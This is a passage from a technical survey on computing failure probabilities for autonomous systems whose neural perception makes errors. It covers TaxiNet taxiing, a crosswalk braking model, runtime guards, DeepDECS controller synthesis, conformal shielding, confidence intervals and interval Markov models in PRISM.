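The correct command is slightly more likely than the correct pair of estimates, because some errors cancel. For example, if the network estimates that an airplane is too far right and pointing left, the resulting command is to go straight, which can be correct even though both estimates are wrong.

No first move can cause an error. A left turn takes the airplane to the left bin with a left heading, and a right turn takes it to the right bin with a right heading. A second turn in the same direction then breaks the heading limit. On the right-hand side, the controller turns right again if the network reports "centre" with "left", or any left position with "straight" or "left":

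$$0.339 \times 0.107 + 0.001 \times (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368.$$

On the left-hand side, the corresponding probability is only 0.00004. The chance of a heading error within two steps is therefore

$$0.2658 \times 0.0368 + 0.1207 \times 0.00004 \approx 0.0098.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the right-hand side, where TaxiNet correctly classifies the heading in only about half of the images. If it classified right headings as reliably as left ones, the two-step probability would fall below 0.0001.

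Repeating the calculation for longer runs gives:

| Moves | Heading beyond 35 degrees | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0098 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.079 |

After the first few moves, a little over 2% of the remaining airplanes fail at each further move. The ten-move total, 0.175, is far below the 0.49 from the three-position model of the same airplane, but a move means something different in each model. The airplane crosses at most one position bin per move in both, so it can go from the centre off the taxiway in two moves in the coarse model but needs at least three in the finer one. Converting either figure to a risk per minute requires specifying how long a move lasts.

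### Published results and their assumptions

Păsăreanu and colleagues plotted both error probabilities against `N`. A query with `N=30` took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. They also found lower error probabilities for a version with a run-time guard, and computed confidence intervals for short runs.

Every state of this model can eventually lead to an error, so without a horizon to limit the number of moves, one of the two errors is certain. Păsăreanu and colleagues justify a short horizon by the system's design, in which a separate planning layer sets waypoints along the taxiway and the controller steers only from one waypoint to the next. That argument covers only a single segment between waypoints. If a route had ten segments of three moves each, and the airplane began each segment centred and straight, the probability of an error somewhere along the route would be about 0.23.

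Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their analysis as "average-case" rather than worst-case. Their industrial partner, Boeing, cared more about trends than exact values because the system was at an early stage. The trend of most interest was that a more accurate network makes the airplane safer. Boeing began retraining the network after seeing the confusion matrices.

The figures depend on representative test images, a fixed image distribution, and the stated assumption that errors in position and heading are independent of each other. Assuming independence keeps the Markov chain small.

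Assuming that the two errors are independent can have a large effect on the computed risk. The dangerous second right turn above requires two mistakes in the same image, "centre" instead of "right" and "left" instead of "right". If the mistakes are independent, their joint probability is 0.036. If every image with the heading mistake also had the position mistake, the joint probability would be 0.107, and the two-step risk would rise from 0.0098 to about 0.028, even with the first move unchanged. If the two mistakes never occurred together, the risk would be close to zero. The two published matrices are compatible with both cases.

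Separate matrices also don't show whether position influences heading errors. The row for a straight heading pools images from all five positions, so its 0.304 depends on how many images the test set contains from each. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that one could build a single matrix for position and heading together. It would have 15 rows, and the 398 far-left images would be split among three of them.

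### A car approaching a pedestrian

Two years before the TaxiNet study, Badithela and colleagues used the same construction on a car approaching a crosswalk. Their example is less realistic, but it clearly shows how the controller determines how serious each error is.

The road consists of 65 cells, and the crosswalk is next to cell 57. Beside it stands a pedestrian, another object, or nothing, and this does not change during the approach. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop in cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop there, and it must never stop in an earlier cell. At each step, the network classifies the scene from wherever the car is, and the controller treats the label as true:

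| Label | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | brakes so as to stop in cell 56 |
| Object | slows to speed 1 and continues |
| Empty | accelerates to its maximum speed |

Speed changes by at most one cell per step in each step. The first confusion matrix in the study contains these illustrative probabilities, rearranged here so that the true classes are in the rows:

| True scene | "Pedestrian" | "Object" | "Empty" |
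|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Badithela and colleagues combine these probabilities with the controller to build a separate Markov chain for each true scene. Storm then computes the probability that the car meets its requirements.

With a maximum speed of 1, the car can stop within one step, so only the last label before cell 56 matters. The car stops for a pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 0.67, and correctly passes an object with probability 13/15, or 0.87.

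A car that starts in the first cell at speed 10 has no such slack. Braking by one unit per step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and comes to rest exactly in cell 56, provided that it brakes at every step. During the first nine steps, the labels "pedestrian" and "object" are equally good, since both make the car slow down. At the tenth, only "pedestrian" will do. The probability of stopping correctly is

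$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^{9} \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.0895.$$

(The study's printed value, 0.895, has a misplaced decimal point.) With the same network, the car stops for two pedestrians out of three or for one out of eleven, depending on its speed.

### Why higher recall need not make the system safer

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the network labels as pedestrians. Precision is, roughly, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Developers can usually raise one at the expense of the other by moving a decision threshold, and in safety-critical systems they tend to favour recall. Badithela and colleagues tested this habit by constructing confusion matrices from chosen pairs of precision $p$ and recall $r$. In their construction, the probability of a false "pedestrian" label is

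$$\frac{r}{2}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

for each of the other two scenes. For a car with maximum speed 1, two such networks compare as follows:

| | Recall 0.9, precision 0.7 | Recall 0.7, precision 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for a pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Passes an object without stopping | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern at a maximum speed of 5. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian and less likely to drive on when there was none. No choice of precision and recall was best for all requirements.

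The second network meets the requirements more often overall if fewer than about 43% of approaches involve a pedestrian and the rest involve an object. But this comparison treats a needless stop as equal to a failure to stop for a person, which few engineers would accept. A needless stop can be dangerous, for example when another car follows closely, but the model contains no other cars. On this evidence, favouring recall is still reasonable if protecting pedestrians is the overriding aim.

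The car that starts at speed 10 provides a better argument, because higher recall can make it less likely to stop for a pedestrian. If the example's network, whose recall is 0.67, is replaced with one that recognises pedestrians with probability 0.75 and otherwise reports an empty crosswalk, the probability of stopping falls from 0.0895 to $0.75^{10}$, or about 0.056. The old network sometimes mistook a pedestrian for an object, which hardly mattered because the car slowed down anyway. The new one makes fewer mistakes, but all of them prevent the car from braking. The full row of the confusion matrix separates these two kinds of mistake, which recall combines.

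One could adjust the score to give dangerous errors more weight. *EPSM* (2025) does this for object and lane detection in automated driving, using models of how critical and how severe an error would be. It describes its safety score as more meaningful than existing ones, but states that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. In the crosswalk example, the weight of an "object" label would have to change between the ninth and tenth steps, and the timing of this change depends on the controller and the car's speed.

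### Error rates that depend on distance

The crosswalk model uses the same matrix at every distance, though a nearby pedestrian is usually easier to recognise than a distant one. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, therefore divide the test data into distance bands and build a separate matrix for each. Each state uses the matrix for the object's band, so the transition probabilities change as the car approaches, but the Markov chain stays the same size.

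*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) applied distance-dependent confusion matrices to the object detector YOLOv3, using 85 street scenes from the public driving dataset nuScenes and distance bands 10 metres wide. For cars at low speed, these matrices roughly doubled the computed probability of meeting the requirements, because a slow car can still react to the labels it receives close to the crosswalk, where the detector is most accurate.

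Even so, the probability was only around 20% at a maximum speed of 1. YOLOv3 detected 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%) within 10 metres, and a car this slow depends almost entirely on detection at that range. The detector was trained on a different dataset and used a single camera. Badithela and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the method and did not look for the best detector. In a test with randomly generated confusion matrices, the probability came close to 1 only when the network recognised more than 99% of pedestrians.

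This nearest-band matrix contains no false alarms because the method ignores detections that match no labelled object. The matrix therefore does not measure how often the car would stop at an empty crosswalk, which is one side of the trade-off between precision and recall.

*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, repeats the experiment with PointPillars, a detector that uses laser measurements (lidar) instead of camera images. Its counts, from 6,019 lidar scans, give these recognition rates:

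| Distance | Pedestrians | Obstacles, including vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 69% |
| 41–50 m | – | 62% |
| All distances | 63% | 76% |

For obstacles, the pooled rate of 76% is far too pessimistic close to the car and too optimistic far away. For pedestrians, the pooled rate is about right at every distance, so splitting by distance gains little. The benefit of the extra matrices therefore depends on the sensor and the type of object, and splitting leaves fewer test examples in each distance band.

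The chapter also derives distance-dependent requirements for a network that does not exist yet. It starts from a contract for the whole car, in which the required probability of handling a pedestrian correctly falls with the distance $d$ to the crosswalk, from 0.89 at one unit to zero at ten. Sampling many confusion matrices and fitting a straight line below the results gives a lower bound on that probability in terms of the recognition rate $\mathit{TP}$. Combining the two yields

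$$1.58\,\mathit{TP} - 0.622 \;\ge\; 0.99\,(1 - 0.1d) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathit{TP} \;\ge\; 1.02 - 0.063\,d,$$

with a minimum of 0.6 in all cases. The developers of the detector would have to recognise pedestrians with probability 0.96 at one unit and 0.71 at five. Because the line comes from sampled matrices, it could lie too high for a matrix that nobody sampled.

### Labels that match the controller's decisions

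Several people often wait at a crosswalk together. An ordinary confusion matrix counts each of them separately, but the car stops as soon as it detects one. If the detector finds one pedestrian in a group of three, the matrix records two errors even though the car correctly stops.

The 2022 paper by Badithela and colleagues replaces the object classes with logical formulas that the controller uses. With the statements "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an obstacle", every scene has one of four labels: neither, only the first, only the second, or both. In general, $n$ statements give $2^n$ labels. For each image and distance band, the method determines which statements are true and which follow from the detector's output, then adds one to the matching cell of the confusion matrix. A controller that treated bicycles differently from parked cars would need another statement to distinguish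 them.

Formula labels also remove the assumption that the detector's errors on the objects in a group are independent. To handle a group with an ordinary matrix, Badithela and colleagues multiply the probabilities for the individual objects. Suppose the detector misses each of three pedestrians with probability 0.8. Independence implies that it misses all three with probability $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. If darkness causes the misses, it may miss all three together, and the true probability may be as high as 0.8. A formula-labelled matrix records how often the detector missed the whole group, so it accounts for shared causes within an image. Errors in different distance bands can still depend on each other. The 2022 paper assumes that objects in a single band determine the car's next move, and suggests treating the bands as independent when objects in more than one band matter.

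The new labels raise the recognition rate within 10 metres on the YOLOv3 data. The detector found 20% of individual pedestrians, but it gave the correct label in 22 (27%) of the 81 cases in which only pedestrians were present. As a result, the probability that the car meets its requirements also rises. Badithela and colleagues describe the result as less conservative.

A less conservative figure can also be too generous, as the thesis chapter points out. A lidar sensor looks in all directions, so a distance band is a ring around the car. If a person is standing on the crosswalk ahead and another on the pavement behind, detecting only the one behind makes "there is a pedestrian" true, and the matrix records a success. The chapter therefore cuts each ring into patches about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a car, and evaluates the statements in each patch. Within 10 metres, this changes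 the rate for scenes with only pedestrians:

| What counts as one case | Correct |
|---|---|
| Each pedestrian | 64% |
| Each ring around the car | 72% |
| Each car-width patch | 65% |

In this dataset, most of the apparent gain from formula labels disappears once the labels refer to places that matter for driving. The resulting probability for the whole car lies between the probabilities from the other two methods.

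All of these probabilities are far below the range of $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-9}$ that the chapter gives as typical expectations for such applications. According to the chapter, combining several sensors should give better results, as should tracking, in which the car keeps an object in memory after detecting it once. With tracking, the car's behavior no longer depends only on the current label, so the states of its Markov chain would have to include the contents of that memory.

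## Run-time guards and controllers built around the error model

A system can cope with a bad image by remembering earlier detections, or by recognising that the image is bad and refusing to act on it. A run-time guard takes the second approach. It checks every input during operation and rejects those on which the network is likely to be wrong. In a probabilistic model, a guard changes the error rates and adds the possibility that the system receives no estimate.

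### Splitting the confusion matrix

Păsăreanu and colleagues built a guard for TaxiNet from rules about the network's internal values. They took 5,554 labelled images, separate from the 11,108 used for the confusion matrix, and recorded the values of 160 neurons in the last three layers before the output. They marked an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. A decision-tree learner then searched for combinations of neuron values that occurred only with wrong estimates. One rule has eight conditions, such as "neuron 85 of the first layer is at most −0.998", and matched 755 images, all of which the network got wrong.

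The guard uses only the rules that matched many images. Checking them takes little time, because the network computes the neuron values anyway, but it requires access to the network's internals. Standard checks of a network's confidence or robustness were not an option, partly because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes and the training data were unavailable.

Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the guard. This splits the confusion matrix in two, one for images that pass and one for images that fail. For the heading, the two parts compare as follows:

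| True heading | Images that pass | Correct if passed | Correct if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5538 of 7035 (79%) | 73% | 48% |
| Left | 1991 of 2101 (95%) | 96% | 98% |
| Right | 1596 of 1972 (81%) | 63% | 2% |
| All | 9125 of 11,108 (82%) | 76% | 42% |

With the guard, heading accuracy rises from 69.99% to 76%, and position accuracy from 62.39% to 65.78%. The guard also discards 840 images whose heading class was correct, because its rules target errors in metres and degrees rather than in the controller's bins. It works best where the network is least accurate. When the airplane points right, the network classifies only 9 of the 376 rejected images correctly.

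### Rejection, re-reading and aborting

When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row it aborts, which could mean slowing down, alerting an operator or, as Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, suggests, handing control to the pilot. The PRISM model needs one extra command at the start of each turn of the loop (with simplified variable names):

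```
const M = 10;
[] t=0 & i<M -> 0.821:(t'=1)&(i'=0) + 0.179:(i'=i+1);
```

The variable `i` counts consecutive rejections. When it reaches 10, no command applies and the run ends. The perception commands that follow use only the matrix for images that pass.

The most dangerous heading mistake in the unguarded model was "left" for an airplane that points right. Its probability drops from 0.107 to 0.048, because the guard catches 135 of the 211 images involved. Păsăreanu and colleagues show the effect on the whole system only as curves, but one can compute the values from their two published models:

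| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Heading beyond 35 degrees within 2 moves | 0.0098 | 0.0043 |
| Off the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.0091 | 0.0040 |
| Heading beyond 35 degrees within 29 moves | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Off the taxiway within 29 moves | 0.21 | 0.14 |

A gain of six percentage points in heading accuracy and three in position accuracy more than halves the short-run risk. Over 29 moves, the total failure probability falls from 0.47 to 0.27. The risk of leaving the taxiway falls less than the risk of turning too far, partly because airplanes that no longer turn too far can still leave the taxiway later.

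In this model the guard has almost no downside. Re-reading takes no time, so the airplane stays still until an image passes, and the probability of ten rejections in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. Over 30 turns of the loop, that is roughly one abort in a million runs.

Both figures require each new image to be an independent draw. Ten pictures taken in quick succession from nearly the same spot will often show the same glare or skid mark. Suppose that on 1% of moves the airplane is somewhere the guard rejects every image. The abort probability per move is then at least 0.01, about 300,000 times the model's figure, and roughly a quarter of 29-move runs end in an abort. The failure probabilities in the table may also be too low, because the model uses the same error rates after nine rejections as after none, and an image that passes after nine rejections probably comes from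 difficult conditions. The model could give each condition its own pass rate and error rates, much as Watson and colleagues build separate perception models for different environments.

Using a single pass rate of 82.1% for all headings matters less. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that each state could have its own rate, but as long as re-reading carries no penalty, the rate affects little except the probability of an abort. For a straight heading, the probability of ten independent rejections would be about 2 in 10 million.

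### DeepDECS: letting the controller see the result of the check

TaxiNet's guard discards every estimate that fails the check, although many of them are correct. A controller could instead receive both the estimate and the check's result, and act more cautiously when the check fails. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeepDECS, a method that designs such controllers automatically.

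The confidence check passes if the network assigns its answer a probability of at least 0.8 after calibration, which makes the probabilities more realistic. The robustness check passes if a verification tool proves that the answer stays the same for every input within a distance of 0.05 of the original. Neither check proves that the answer is correct.

With $n$ checks there are $2^n$ combinations of results, and each combination $v$ has its own confusion matrix $C_v$. For an input of true class $k$, the probability that the network answers $\hat k$ and the checks return $v$ is

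$$p_{k\hat k v} = \frac{C_v(k,\hat k)}{\text{number of test inputs of class } k}.$$

In their first case study, a mobile robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. The network predicts from the agent's relative position, speed, heading and rate of turn whether the two will collide. Its answers on 49,000 test inputs, split by the confidence check, give these probabilities:

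| True situation | "Collision", pass | "Collision", fail | "Clear", pass | "Clear", fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On collision course | 0.410 | 0.496 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Not on collision course | 0.029 | 0.195 | 0.579 | 0.198 |

The network is right on 95% of the inputs that pass and on 56% of those that fail. (The worked example in the article divides by the number of passing or failing inputs in each class, so its probabilities differ from these.)

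#### From a perfect-perception model to a controller

The engineer writes a PRISM model in which the controller has access to the true situation $k$. A tool then adds two variables, the network's answer $\hat k$ and the check results $v$. At each observation of the environment, the tool multiplies the probability of the new situation by $p_{k\hat k v}$. It also rewrites the controller so that its decisions depend on $\hat k$ and $v$ instead of $k$. The true situation stays in the model because it determines whether a collision occurs.

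The model leaves the controller's decisions as unknowns. For the robot, these are the probabilities of waiting after each combination of answer and check result. The model is therefore a parametric Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are formulas containing these unknowns, and each choice of values gives a different controller. DeepDECS searches for values that meet all the requirements and are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other controller does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

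The robot model is small enough to solve by hand. At each waypoint, another agent is present with probability 0.8, and if so, it is on a collision course with probability 0.25. The robot either proceeds or waits 5 seconds and looks again. Let $w$ be the probability that it waits when on a collision course, and $w'$ the probability that it waits when an agent is present but not on a collision course. Both are sums of entries in the table above, weighted by the controller's waiting probabilities. The collision probability $c$ satisfies

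$$c = 0.2\,(1-w) + (0.2\,w + 0.6\,w')\,c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c = \frac{0.2\,(1-w)}{1 - 0.2\,w - 0.6\,w'}.$$

Three possible controllers then compare as follows:

| The robot waits after | Collision probability | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| every "collision" | 0.028 | 2.3 s |
| every "collision", and every "clear" that fails the check | 0.012 | 4.0 s |
| every "collision", and 83% of all "clear" answers, chosen at random | 0.012 | 12.6 s |

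The last controller has no access to the check, so it cannot identify which "clear" answers may be unreliable. It has to wait three times as long as the second controller to be as safe.

#### Results of the two case studies

For the robot, Calinescu and colleagues required a collision-free trip with probability at least 0.9 and looked for the best trade-offs between safety and travel time. They varied each waiting probability in steps of 0.1, which gives 14,641 controllers with one check, and analysed them all with PRISM. The search took less than an hour on a laptop. The requirement is stated for a journey, but the model covers only the stretch from one waypoint to the next. As on the taxiway, the risk adds up. If the robot has a 0.9 probability of avoiding a collision on each stretch, its probability of avoiding one over ten independent stretches is 0.35.

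The second case study is a self-driving car that may prompt the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using eye movement, heart rate, skin response and data from the car. The controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. The requirements limit the expected risk and the expected nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip, and the objectives are to minimize both. The data came from a study with human drivers in a simulator. There were too many controllers to try all of them, so a genetic algorithm searched for good ones in five hours on five processors.

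To measure how much the checks help, Calinescu and colleagues computed the best trade-offs for a controller with perfect perception, then the average distance from these to the nearest trade-off that each real controller set achieves. An earlier version of the work, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), gives these distances, with a weaker safety requirement of 0.75 for the robot:

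| Checks used | Robot | Driver alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

The columns have different units, so values can only be compared within a column. In both systems the first check brings most of the benefit, and the 2024 article reports the same pattern. The checks take 0.2 to 110 milliseconds per prediction. That is negligible for a driver-attention system, for which the relevant United Nations regulation allows 30 seconds, but could be too long for a controller that has to react to every camera frame.

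### What the DeepDECS guarantee depends on

Calinescu and colleagues call their controllers "correct-by-construction". They prove that the rewritten model is a valid Markov chain in which the controller never uses the true situation. They also prove that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse, because a controller can always ignore the new result. Even a check that is usually wrong helps, because the controller can treat its result as evidence for the opposite.

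These proofs assume that the probabilities $p_{k\hat k v}$ are exact. In practice they are estimated from test data, and each additional check divides the same data among twice as many matrices, which makes the estimates less reliable. The search also selects the controller that performs best under the estimated probabilities, which favours controllers that benefit from estimation errors.

The test set must also represent the conditions of operation, which Calinescu and colleagues name as a key limitation. In an example from Fan and Lin's *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), the network initially detects 95% of impending collisions, and the best controller waits exactly when the network predicts one. After the environment changes, the network detects only 8%. With the same controller, the computed probability of a collision-free trip falls from 93.51% to 78.78%,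 below the required 90%. Fan and Lin respond by retraining the network and synthesising a new controller during operation.

The true drop in this example is larger than reported. The reported figures match a model in which the "on collision course" variable keeps its old value when the robot waits and the other agent then leaves, so the model counts a collision even though the robot drives off safely. The PRISM listing in the 2024 DeepDECS article has the same flaw. If only real collisions count, as in the hand calculation above, the probability falls from 98.7% to 79.1%. A synthesised controller is correct only with respect to its model, including the model's definition of a collision.

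Waiting relies on the same assumption as re-reading in TaxiNet. After each wait, the model draws a new situation and network error, independent of the previous ones. If the other agent is still in the way and the network repeats its mistake, waiting does not help. Calinescu and colleagues tested their robot controllers on simulated journeys of up to 10,000 waypoints, and the results approached the predictions as the journeys grew longer. This supports the model's averages within the simulator, but the network's training and test data also came from that simulator.

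### Acting only when every plausible state allows it

A controller can also receive several possible states instead of one estimate with a warning. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns the network's output into a set of states. Calibration on labelled images ensures that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for new images from the same distribution.

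A shield then restricts the controller's actions. A model with perfect perception determines which actions are acceptable in each true state. An action is acceptable if it keeps the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a chosen number of steps below a limit $\lambda$, assuming the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set. Building the shield requires no model of the camera or the network.

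Sometimes the states in the set have no allowed action in common. In the coarse taxiway model, one state allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. If the set contains both, the airplane has to abort or hand over control. Larger sets are more likely to contain the true state but also more likely to leave the airplane with no allowed action.

For perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $m$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^m$, if the system starts safe and never gets stuck. A per-action limit of $\lambda = 0.01$ therefore permits a risk of up to about 0.26 over 30 steps. For imperfect perception, they aim only for a local guarantee that, with high probability, the chosen action is safe if perception is perfect from then on. Even this guarantee requires calibration images from the states that the shielded airplane visits,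 which depend partly on the shield itself.

They therefore also measured the safety of the whole system by model checking, using a confusion matrix that records how often the network returns each set of states. On TaxiNet, their shield can lower the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that assumes perfect perception. Calculating how often the airplane fails still requires error probabilities, although the shield chooses its actions without them.

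## Probability intervals from limited test data

An error probability calculated by dividing a count by a total carries no guarantee. Suppose the braking network's miss rate of 0.1 comes from missing 10 of 100 test images. A network with a true miss rate of 0.13 would miss ten or fewer images in about 23% of such tests. Its collision probability over three frames is $0.13^3 = 0.0022$, more than double the 0.001 that the model checker computes. Păsăreanu and colleagues warn that the estimates in a confusion matrix can be off by an arbitrary amount.

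A confidence interval replaces the single number with a range. For 10 misses in 100 images, the 95% interval runs from 0.049 to 0.176, so the collision probability lies between about 0.0001 and 0.0055. With 100 misses in 1,000 images, the interval shrinks to 0.082–0.120 and the collision probability to 0.0006–0.0017. The resulting claim contains two different probabilities, which *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* writes as a nested guarantee:

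$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\bigl[\,\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta\,\bigr] \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is over runs of the vehicle, and $\beta$ limits the vehicle's chance of failure. The outer probability is the confidence level, which is over the collection of test data. If many teams each collected a fresh test set and computed a bound, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of them would obtain a correct bound.

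### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Suppose the network gives a certain estimate in $n$ of $N$ independent test images. The Clopper-Pearson interval $[\ell, u]$ excludes every rate that would make this count surprisingly high or surprisingly low. Its limits solve

$$\Pr[X \ge n \mid \text{rate } \ell] = \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \Pr[X \le n \mid \text{rate } u] = \frac{\delta}{2},$$

where $X$ is the number of such estimates in $N$ images. If $n = 0$, the lower limit is 0, and if $n = N$, the upper limit is 1. Statistical software finds both limits from the quantiles of a beta distribution:

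$$\ell = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\bigl(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, n,\, N-n+1\bigr), \qquad u = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\bigl(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, n+1,\, N-n\bigr).$$

The interval contains the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ for any sample size, because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation. This also makes it somewhat wider than the alternatives. The guarantee requires independent images. Ten near-identical frames from one pass along a taxiway count as ten images in the formula but contain little more information than one.

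### One confidence level for the whole table

A perception model has many entries, and the safety result depends on all of them. If each interval has a 5% chance of missing its true value, a table with 34 entries may well contain a wrong one. The union bound limits the probability that at least one of $m$ intervals is wrong to the sum of their individual error probabilities. Giving each interval an error level of $\delta/m$ therefore keeps this probability at or below $\delta$. The bound holds even if the entries depend on each other, as they do here because the probabilities in a row sum to 1.

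TaxiNet has nine heading entries and 25 position entries. For the 1,972 images in which the airplane points right, the intervals at 95% confidence are:

| Estimate | Count | Share | Each entry alone | All 3 entries in the row | All 34 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 744 | 0.377 | 0.356–0.399 | 0.351–0.404 | 0.343–0.413 |
| Left | 211 | 0.107 | 0.094–0.121 | 0.091–0.125 | 0.086–0.131 |
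| Right | 1017 | 0.516 | 0.493–0.538 | 0.489–0.543 | 0.480–0.552 |

Covering the whole table makes the intervals about 60% wider than covering one entry. This increase is modest and grows slowly with the size of the table. Sample size matters more, and halving the width takes four times as many images.

The algorithm in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* divides $\delta$ by the number of possible estimates, which is too small a number because it covers only one row, the intervals for a single true state. The paper's running example, a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill, has roughly 1,000 true states with 11 possible estimates each. At $\delta = 0.05$, this correction alone allows around 50 of the rows to contain a wrong interval, but the safety theorem assumes that every interval is right. Dividing by all 11,000 entries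 would fix this but widen intervals based on large counts by about another 60%.

### Interval Markov chains and interval MDPs

An interval Markov chain gives each transition from $s$ to $s'$ a range of probabilities $[\ell(s,s'), u(s,s')]$. It represents every Markov chain whose transition probabilities lie within these ranges. An interval MDP has such ranges for every action in every state. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the model includes the true system, so the true failure probability can't exceed the largest one the model allows. One range per bin is enough only if the network behaves the same way throughout the bin, which is doubtful when states are continuous.

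The solver finds the largest failure probability by value iteration. Let $V_k(s)$ be the worst-case chance of an error within $k$ moves from state $s$. Each round computes

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a}\; \max_{p \,\in\, \Delta(s,a)}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_k(s'),$$

where $\Delta(s,a)$ contains the distributions that fit the ranges for action $a$. The inner maximum looks like an optimisation problem, but sorting solves it.

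Take an airplane in TaxiNet's right-hand bin that points right, and suppose the network has just placed it at the centre. The network now estimates the heading. With the row intervals from the table above, and one more move to follow, the possible outcomes are:

| Heading estimate | Range | What the airplane does | Chance of an error by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.091–0.125 | turns right, beyond the heading limit | 1 |
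| Straight | 0.351–0.404 | continues to the far right | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.489–0.543 | turns left and straightens out | 0 |

The 0.2 is a rounded value from the previous round. To find the worst case:

1. Set every probability to its lower limit. They sum to 0.931, which leaves 0.069 to distribute.
2. Give as much as possible to the worst outcome. "Left" rises by 0.034 to its upper limit of 0.125, leaving 0.035.
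3. Give the rest to the next worst outcome. "Straight" rises to 0.386, and "right" stays at 0.489.

The worst-case value is $0.125 \times 1 + 0.386 \times 0.2 = 0.202$. Filling up the outcomes in the opposite order gives a best case of 0.164, and the point estimates give 0.182.

Repeating this for every state over two moves, using the ranges that cover all 34 entries, gives a chance of a heading error between roughly 0.007 and 0.015. The confusion matrix alone gave 0.0098. The upper bound holds with 95% confidence, provided the test images are representative and errors in position and heading are independent of each other.

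Without a limit on the number of moves, the solver needs a stopping rule. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps a lower and an upper value for each state, starting at 0 and 1, and updates each value with its own worst-case choice of probabilities. The gap between the two values limits how far off the answer can be.

### Unknown but fixed, or free to change

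A probability interval can be read in two ways, and *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains* covers both. In the first, the true probability is a fixed but unknown number in the interval, so the model describes a family of ordinary Markov chains. In the second, the probability can change within the interval each time the system visits the state, so the model is an MDP in which an adversary picks the distribution at each visit.

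Value iteration chooses the distribution again in every round, so it follows the second reading. Volk and colleagues note that both readings give the same probability of ever reaching a set of states and the same expected rewards. The results can differ when the number of steps is limited, because the worst distribution with one step left may not be the worst with ten steps left.

The bounds are conservative to a larger degree because solvers choose a probability from the interval separately for each state, even if one unknown rate governs them all. Suppose that when a car misses an obstacle in one frame and detects it in the next, it brakes so hard that the car behind hits it. The miss rate $p$ lies between 0.05 and 0.15. If it is the same in both frames, the probability of this accident is $p(1-p)$, which is at most $0.15 \times 0.85 = 0.1275$. A solver that treats the frames separately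 uses a miss rate of 0.15 for the first and 0.05 for the second, and returns $0.15 \times 0.95 = 0.1425$.

In the original three-frame example, the two calculations agree because every miss makes a collision more likely, so the worst case always uses the upper limit of the miss rate. Extra caution arises when the same error raises the risk in some states and lowers it in others. In TaxiNet, for example, a mistaken "left" causes a heading error in some positions and helps in others. The bound is still never too low, and it also holds when error rates vary during a run, as long as each stays inside its range.

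A parametric model uses one symbol for a rate wherever it occurs, so a shared rate has the same value throughout the model. Storm can check a whole region of values for such symbols without deriving a formula for the failure probability. Volk and colleagues write that the size of this formula "generally explodes". If the distribution over the unknown rates is known or can be sampled, engineers can use the methods in Badings (2025), which sample parameter values and assume nothing about the distribution's shape.

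### Support in PRISM and Storm

PRISM has supported interval Markov chains and interval MDPs since version 4.8, from July 2023. According to PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, the user simply writes a range where a probability would stand. The row for a right heading becomes:

```
[] t=2 & hd=2 -> [0.343,0.413]:(eh'=0)&(t'=3)
               + [0.086,0.131]:(eh'=1)&(t'=3)
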